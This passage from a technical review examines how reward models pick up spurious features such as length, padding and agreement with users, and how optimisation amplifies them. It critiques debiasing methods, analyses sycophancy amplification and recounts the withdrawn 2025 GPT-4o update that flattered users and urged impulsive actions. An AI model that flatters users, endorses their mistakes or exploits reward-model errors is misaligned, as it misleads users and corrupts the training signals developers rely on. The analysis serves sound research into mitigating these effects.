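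Yang and colleagues also compared CausalRM with ODIN and the MMD penalty, and specified which feature those two methods should ignore. With the planted phrase, ODIN reached 66.7% and MMD 67.1% on the same-source test, below CausalRM's 70.6%. To measure sensitivity to length, Yang and colleagues grouped correct mathematics solutions by length and calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for MMD and 0.12 for ODIN. Using only correct solutions removes one large difference in quality, but longer solutions probably belong to harder problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate length as editing the same solution would. The ordinary models in this test also gave longer solutions lower scores, whereas the usual complaint about chatbots is that longer answers score higher.

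In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one and left everything else unchanged. CausalRM lowered its score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. When they corrected a wrong answer, CausalRM raised its score in 86.6% of cases and the ordinary model in 63.7%. Whatever the explanation, CausalRM's scores responded more reliably to whether the final answer was correct.

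### Adjusting for who judged each pair

None of the methods so far corrects annotator confounding. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, address it with backdoor adjustment, a standard formula from causal inference for removing the influence of a recorded confounder. If $U$ is the confounder, such as the annotator's aim, the adjusted probability of a label is

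$$P(L \mid \mathrm{do}(x,y_1,y_2)) = \sum_u P(L \mid x,y_1,y_2,u)\,P(u).$$

The expression $\mathrm{do}(x,y_1,y_2)$ means that someone assigns the pair, so the annotator's aim no longer affects who sees it. The formula calculates the win rate separately for each aim, then weights the results by how common each aim is overall. Ordinary training weights them by how common each aim is among the people who judged that kind of pair.

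Suppose the prompts ask about medicines, and each pair contrasts a detailed answer with a cautious one. Annotators judging harmlessness saw 900 such pairs and annotators judging helpfulness saw 100.

| Annotator's aim | Pairs | Detailed answer wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| Helpfulness | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 350 | 35% |

If the two aims are equally common across the whole dataset, the adjusted win rate is $0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 80\% = 55\%$. The difference in Bradley–Terry scores changes from −0.62 to +0.20, so the detailed answer now ranks above the cautious one. With two aims, Le and colleagues give each a weight of one half. A developer whose users mostly want help could choose other weights, because the right mixture depends on the target, not the labels.

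The formula works only if the developer has recorded every confounder and the data have overlap. Le and colleagues don't list overlap as a condition, and HH-RLHF, one of their two datasets, has almost none.

The adjustment doesn't reduce a bias that all annotators share. If both groups favour padded answers, so does any weighted average of their choices. The adjustment also can't correct a sampling correlation in the responses unless the recorded confounder caused it.

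### How Causal DPO applies the adjustment

Le and colleagues put each possible value of the confounder into the prompt and average the DPO loss over $K$ values:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,u_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,u_k)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,u_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,u_k)}\right)\right]$$

The problem with this loss is that the winner $y_w$ stays the same for every $u_k$, although only one annotator, with one aim, judged the pair. In the example, the model would train on all 1,000 labels twice, once with "harmlessness" in the prompt and once with "helpfulness". The best fit is 35% in both cases, so the average is still the unadjusted win rate. To obtain 55%, the developer would have to train on each label with only its annotator's aim in the prompt, then average the predictions over both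 aims.

The experiments don't establish whether the method removes confounding. Le and colleagues trained three language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF and on SHP, a Reddit dataset in which the confounder is the forum. On SHP, accuracy on held-out pairs was 58.6–60.6% with DPO and 63.7–64.5% with their method. On HH-RLHF, it was 57.4–60.2% with DPO and 58.2–62.9% with their method. All the figures are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 pairs and has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

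More importantly, the held-out pairs have the same confounding as the training data, so there is no particular reason to expect a correct adjustment to raise accuracy on them. Accuracy could improve because the model receives each pair several times with different text in the prompt. A more relevant test would use mismatched pairs, such as those that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built for HH-RLHF.

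The researchers also had a language model compare the trained policies' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Causal DPO had the highest win rate in five of six settings, mostly by one or two percentage points. In the sixth, which used the largest model on HH-RLHF, it won 57.5% of comparisons and DPO won 58.2%.

### When data can reveal the useful part

Some methods split a representation into parts, but the data may not determine the right split. If they do, the hidden variable is called identifiable. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove two identifiability results in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*.

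The first assumes that the developer records a surrogate $S$ for the spurious feature, such as a response's length group. Hidden variables $Z$ generate the text through a function that can be reversed. Some of them, $Z_C$, are independent of the surrogate, and the rest, $Z_S$, depend on it. The main assumption is that the surrogate has a rich enough effect. For every event $A$ that depends on $Z_S$, there must be two values of the surrogate for which

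$$P(Z \in A \mid S=s_1) \neq P(Z \in A \mid S=s_2).$$

Under these conditions, a model that matches the distribution of the data recovers $Z_C$ up to a reversible transformation. In outline, the proof is that the learned version of $Z_C$ must have the same distribution for every value of the surrogate. If it depended on $Z_S$, the probability of some event involving it would change with the surrogate, which would violate this requirement.

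Two values of the surrogate are not always enough to satisfy this assumption, although Ng and colleagues state that they are. Suppose a spurious variable follows a normal distribution centred on −1 for short responses and on 1 for long ones, with the same spread. It is equally likely to fall between −1 and 1 in both groups, so the assumption fails. A learned representation could include the variable's size without its sign and still have the same distribution in both groups. By Lyapunov's convexity theorem, if the hidden variables are continuous, some such event is equally likely in every group for any finite number of groups. CausalRM's theoretical guarantee uses the same assumption, with several data sources in place of length groups. It also requires the learned representation to be independent of the source, but CausalRM's training loss does not enforce this.

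The definition of $Z_C$ matters even more for preference data. In the example with 30 good short responses and 70 good long ones, quality isn't independent of the length group, so it belongs to $Z_S$, and a reward model that uses only $Z_C$ loses it. Like the unconditional MMD penalty, the guarantee suits annotator bias in data where quality is balanced across lengths, but not a sampling correlation.

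The second result requires several annotators whose labels the developer can tell apart, but no surrogate. Each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables. If one annotator uses variables 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, they share variables 3 and 4. Ng and colleagues prove that the shared variables are identifiable if the annotators' weights and the responses vary enough. The shared variables are the useful ones if every annotator uses all the useful variables and no spurious variable affects every annotator.

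Both conditions can fail in ordinary annotation. If all annotators like bullet points, bullet points are among the shared variables. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor everyone uses would be indistinguishable from a real one. If only some annotators can spot an invalid proof, validity is not shared, and the method discards it. The result therefore applies to individual quirks of taste, not to a bias the whole pool shares.

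### Testing the learned representation

Ng and colleagues turn the first result into a method they call CARD. It trains an encoder and decoder to compress and reconstruct text, and penalizes statistical dependence between the surrogate and the part of the representation meant to be free of bias. A small network then learns a reward from that part alone. In simulated data with known true variables, the learned and true versions of $Z_C$ predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect recovery.

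The researchers then ran two text experiments, varying how often the spurious feature appeared with the right answer at test time. The table gives each method's accuracy at the least favourable setting. The concept experiment used shoe reviews in which the positive ones mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size.

| Method | Agreeing phrase | Concept in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47% | 31% |
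| Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was the most robust, but 60% is still low for deciding whether a review is positive. In a further test on the reviews, a reward model that used the whole compressed representation, including the spurious part, reached 55%, so compressing the text accounts for most of the rise from 31% to 60%. Removing the spurious part had a clearer effect on bias, reducing the concept's average influence from 0.42 to 0.15. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a surrogate, so the result for several annotators remains theoretical.

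### Choosing a method

Yang et al. and Ng et al. each found that their method beat the MMD penalty, but neither group compared its method with the other's. The table gives one main result for each method and the data behind it, because the percentages come from different tests and can't be ranked.

| Method | What the developer must record | What it assumes | What was shown | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
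| Length term in DPO | Length | One charge per word suits every prompt | Length weight falls by $\alpha/\beta$ | None (derivation for a log-linear policy) |
| ODIN | Length | Length and quality can be scored separately | 68.8% accuracy, against 67.9% for ordinary training | Correct and incorrect mathematics solutions |
| MMD penalty on all responses | The spurious feature | Quality is distributed equally across levels of the feature | Planted phrase in every sample for 62.6% of prompts, against 92.7% | Questions with a planted phrase |
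| MMD penalty within chosen and rejected responses | The spurious feature | Labels are sound, and winners are equally good across levels of the feature, as are losers | Planted phrase in every sample for 19.8% of prompts, against 92.7% | Questions with a planted phrase |
| CausalRM | Nothing beyond the labels | Spurious features will end up in the non-causal part | 70.6% accuracy, against 59.2% | HH-RLHF with a planted phrase |
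| Causal DPO | The confounder for each label | No unrecorded confounders, and overlap | 63.7–64.5% accuracy, against 58.6–60.6% for DPO | SHP, with the same confounding in the test |
| CARD | A surrogate for the spurious feature | Quality is independent of the surrogate | 63% accuracy in the worst case, against 47% | Questions with a planted phrase |

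## Checking the policy after optimisation

A reward model can do well on every set of collected responses and still produce a bad policy. Optimisation favours the highest-scoring responses, and a style feature that adds even a little to the score is more common among those responses than among the rest. A small error in the reward model can therefore cause a large change in the policy's behaviour.

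### How selection magnifies a small error

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses to a prompt is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and 20% of the responses are padded, regardless of quality. A reward model scores each response by its quality, plus 0.1 if it is padded. This reward model is excellent by the usual measure, since it ranks 97% of random pairs correctly. It makes a mistake only when a padded response is worse than an unpadded one by less than 0.1.

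No concise response can score above 1, while a padded one can reach 1.1. Scores above 1 make up only 2% of the policy's responses, but every one of those responses contains padding. With 64 draws, there is a 73% chance that at least one lands in this range, and best-of-N selection must then choose a padded response. If none does, the winner contains padding about 20% of the time. For N of 4 or more, the share of selected responses with padding is therefore almost exactly

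$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.98^{N}.$$

| N | Selected responses with padding | Average quality | Average quality without the padding term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 42% | 0.931 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 78% | 0.962 | 0.985 |
| 256 | 99.5% | 0.981 | 0.996 |

Quality rises all the way down the table, so a developer who only compared the selected responses with ordinary ones would see an improvement. Most of the gain comes early. After that, there are usually several very good responses to choose from, and the choice often depends on padding.

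Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In this example, the exact solution with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of padding by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. The share of responses with padding rises from 20% to 65% at $\beta = 0.05$ and to 97% at $\beta = 0.02$.

### When optimisation increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens to agreement with a user's mistake. Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses a false belief that the user has expressed, and 0 if it doesn't. With $\beta$ again as the strength of the penalty, KL-regularised training changes the rate of endorsement on a prompt by

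$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses to that prompt. Endorsement therefore increases exactly when endorsing responses have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than the others. For best-of-N, the change is $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, Q^{N-1})$, where $Q$ is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. The padding example is a case of this formula with padding in place of endorsement.

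Under weak optimisation, the average rewards of the two groups show which one will become more common. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more and can reverse the direction of the change, so a test at one strength can give the wrong answer about another. Suppose half of the starting model's responses endorse the user's mistake, and all of these score 1. The other half correct it and score 0, except for 5% of them that score 3. Corrections then average only 0.15, and training at $\beta = 1$ raises endorsement from 50% to 58%. But under the stronger optimisation of $\beta = 0.5$, endorsement falls to 26%, because the few corrections that score 3 now receive most of the probability.

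Shapira and colleagues also argue that amplification almost disappears if the starting model rarely endorses mistakes. This holds only when optimisation is fairly light. If the model starts by endorsing 1% of mistakes and training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 150, the endorsement rate rises to 60%.

The reward gap comes from the labels. If these follow the Bradley–Terry model, endorsing responses get the higher average reward exactly when their average log odds of beating a correction are positive. They can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. For example, suppose endorsing responses have a 60% chance of winning in nine-tenths of the pairs and a 1% chance in the rest. They would win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log odds would be −0.09, so corrections would get the higher average reward.

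Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score endorsement of the user's view above accuracy. They used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. The supportive responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions.

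The 30–40% may not all reflect a preference for agreement. The two instructions could also produce different styles, such as a warmer or more assertive tone, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for this or for length. In one of the prompt templates they list, the user suggests the correct answer, so supporting the user there is not a mistake.

With best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward model had scored supportive responses higher and fell on the others. This agrees with the theory, but it was expected because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. A policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting model, but that comparison involved only one pair of models.

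Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops endorsement from increasing is

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ for endorsing and correcting responses. In the example with the rare excellent corrections, $\lambda$ is 0.33 at $\beta = 1$ and zero at $\beta = 0.5$. Of all policies that endorse mistakes no more often than the starting model, the resulting one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would otherwise have produced.

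Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this correction. It keeps whatever sycophancy the starting model already had, and it requires a detector that identifies when a user is wrong and when a response agrees with them. A policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors, for instance by endorsing a belief through selective emphasis.

### How much of the gain was length

The best-known early evidence of amplification concerns length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies with reinforcement learning on three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared answers to open-ended questions; Stack, which ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes; and RLCD, which contains dialogues with automatically generated preferences. To find the gain at equal length, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had risen within each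 bin.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because responses before and after training hardly overlapped in length. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer, and the share of the gain not explained by length was then 15%. Longer responses account for most of the gain in both cases.

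Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as policies trained with the reward model did: 56% against 58% on WebGPT, 59% against 58% on Stack, and 64% against 63% on RLCD. Language models imitating annotators made these comparisons, and they may favour length themselves. That can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight ordinary responses gave even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, which won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training for length under a KL penalty seems to have changed the content as well.

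The reward models caused most of the problem. WebGPT's annotators preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among responses to the same prompt.

Later work finds that length bias persists but isn't universal. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* says that reward models usually favour longer responses, and argues that the relation between length and reward isn't simply linear. Bu and colleagues report from preliminary experiments that not every combination of model and dataset produces the bias. In the CausalRM tests, the bias favoured shorter responses, so a developer should measure its direction before correcting it.

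### When a correction goes too far

Singhal and colleagues found no correction that worked on all three datasets. Balancing the training pairs by length succeeded on Stack, where the new policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary policy. On RLCD, the new policy won only 44%. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing.

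Bu and colleagues measured this drawback more closely on WebGPT. They compared an ordinary reward model, one trained on balanced data, ODIN, and their own method, ALBM. ODIN scores length separately and discards that score, while ALBM keeps it and learns from each prompt how much weight to give it.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Failures where annotators chose the longer answer | Failures where they chose the shorter answer |
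|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on pairs where annotators chose the longer answer. Bu and colleagues interpret these failures as harm on prompts that call for long answers, but they sorted the pairs by which answer annotators chose, and nobody judged separately what each prompt needed. Any reward model that stops favouring length will do worse on pairs where annotators chose the longer answer and better on pairs where they chose the shorter one, even if it judges content exactly as before. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence of harm, at least if the goal is to predict annotators' choices.

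GPT-4o's comparisons of each trained policy with the ordinary policy add some support. The policy from balanced data won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%, and ALBM's won 37% and lost 28%. The policy from balanced data averaged 125 tokens per response, against 261 for the ordinary one, so a judge biased towards longer responses would have rated it lower. ALBM's policy won more often than it lost even though its responses were also shorter than the ordinary policy's, at 228 tokens. ALBM's advantage in reward-model accuracy is less certain, because with Llama 3 as the base model it scored 63.3%, compared with 64.5% for ordinary training.

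### When pressure moves to another feature

A correction can also fix the spurious feature it targets but make something else worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* classifies corrections by comparing the policy optimised against the original reward with the policy optimised against the corrected one. The classification depends on how true quality changes and whether any other spurious feature changes.

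| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The definition includes changes in either direction, so a length correction that also reduced flattery would be a contaminated success. A developer will probably want to count only changes for the worse.

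A simple case shows how the shift occurs. Suppose the features of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is the sum of these features weighted by $c$. The exact KL-regularised solution then moves the average features by $\Sigma c/\beta$. Let the two features be length and confidence, each with variance 1 and weight 0.3, and let $\beta = 0.3$. If longer responses hedge more, the two features might have a correlation of −0.5.

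Training then raises both features by 0.5 standard deviations. If the developer removes the weight on length, length falls to 0.5 standard deviations below its starting level. The rise in confidence doubles to 1 standard deviation, although the weight on confidence hasn't changed, because the reward for length had been limiting it. If the correlation were +0.5, removing the weight on length would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5 standard deviations to 1.

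The outcome therefore depends on how features are correlated in the starting model's own responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses this to prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't identify the outcome. It constructs four cases with the same reward, correction and test set, which differ only in the starting model. Every test score is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response, yet each policy falls into a different category. A second theorem shows that measuring quality and the other features on the policies' own responses is enough to identify the outcome, which follows almost directly from the definitions.

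The paper also demonstrates the effect in training. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
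| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the damage. Without a penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

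It is less clear that a shift towards confidence explains the loss of accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and a strong penalty on length may have harmed the answers directly. The penalty also had no significant effect on how often the model gave in to users, although the same paper found a link between length and sycophancy elsewhere. In 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter. A link between two features in existing responses suggests that training against one might change the other, but testing this requires training a model and measuring both.

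The researchers also re-tested published corrections with best-of-N. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* proposed one of these, which estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it, and reported an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models. In the re-test, with five reward models and all prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

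However, best-of-N chooses among responses to the same prompt. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference. All five reward models favoured longer responses to the same school mathematics problem. Length-adjusted win rates were lower than without the correction for two reward models and higher for two others.

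None of the 30 mitigation works that the paper surveys reports enough to rule out substitution. Twelve show that the policy improved but don't track a stated set of other features. Their corrections may still have worked.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

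The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

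This explanation fits the theory, since adding a reward for agreement or weakening a reward that opposes it would widen the gap in favour of agreeable responses. But OpenAI calls it an early assessment, gives no measurements, and doesn't report training the same update without the user ratings, which would be needed to isolate their effect. The case shows that a developer can release a markedly more sycophantic policy after changing its training, but not that user ratings were the main cause.

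OpenAI is more definite about why its checks failed. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. The metrics for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added as a reward. A policy trained to earn good ratings is likely to do well in a trial that counts them, even if its answers don't serve users better.

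### An acceptance test for a correction

A developer can check a correction with the following test. They should set the pass marks before training anything.

1. Optimise against the original and the corrected reward from the same starting model, with increasing pressure. Best-of-N with N at 4, 16 and 64 is a cheap start, followed by reinforcement learning at two or more values of $\beta$. Repeat with a starting model from another family.
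2. At each level of pressure, measure several style features in the policies' own responses. The set should include at least length, lists, hedging, stated confidence and agreement with users who are wrong. Compare responses to the same prompt.
3. Judge quality without the influence of style. Where answers are checkable, use a program. Elsewhere, have an editor give both responses the same layout and a neutral tone and cut repetition, then ask experts to score accuracy and usefulness without knowing which policy wrote which. Check a sample against the originals, in case the editing removed content.
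4. Add prompts where style matters. Before anyone sees a response, have intended users mark which prompts need a long answer, a short one, a list or plain prose. Include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Judges should see these responses unedited, because here the style is part of the quality.
5. Accept the correction only if the target feature falls where it is spurious, quality holds up in every group of prompts, and no other feature gets worse by more than the agreed margin at any level of pressure.

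With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Tracking ten features at four levels of pressure requires 40 comparisons, and about two will look significant at the 5% level by chance. The developer should therefore repeat any failed comparison on new prompts before rejecting the correction. A passing result applies only to the features the developer measured.

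A correction can also appear to work just because it shrinks the scores. During reinforcement learning, halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The policy stays closer to the starting model, so it picks up less of every bias that training would have added, and less of the improvement. Comparing the policies trained with and without the correction at the same KL divergence from the starting model removes this advantage. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

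If quality falls, *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends applying a fraction of the correction, such as a quarter, a half or three-quarters, and repeating the comparison. If one of these beats the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something readers need, and the developer should try a correction that varies with the prompt, as ALBM does.
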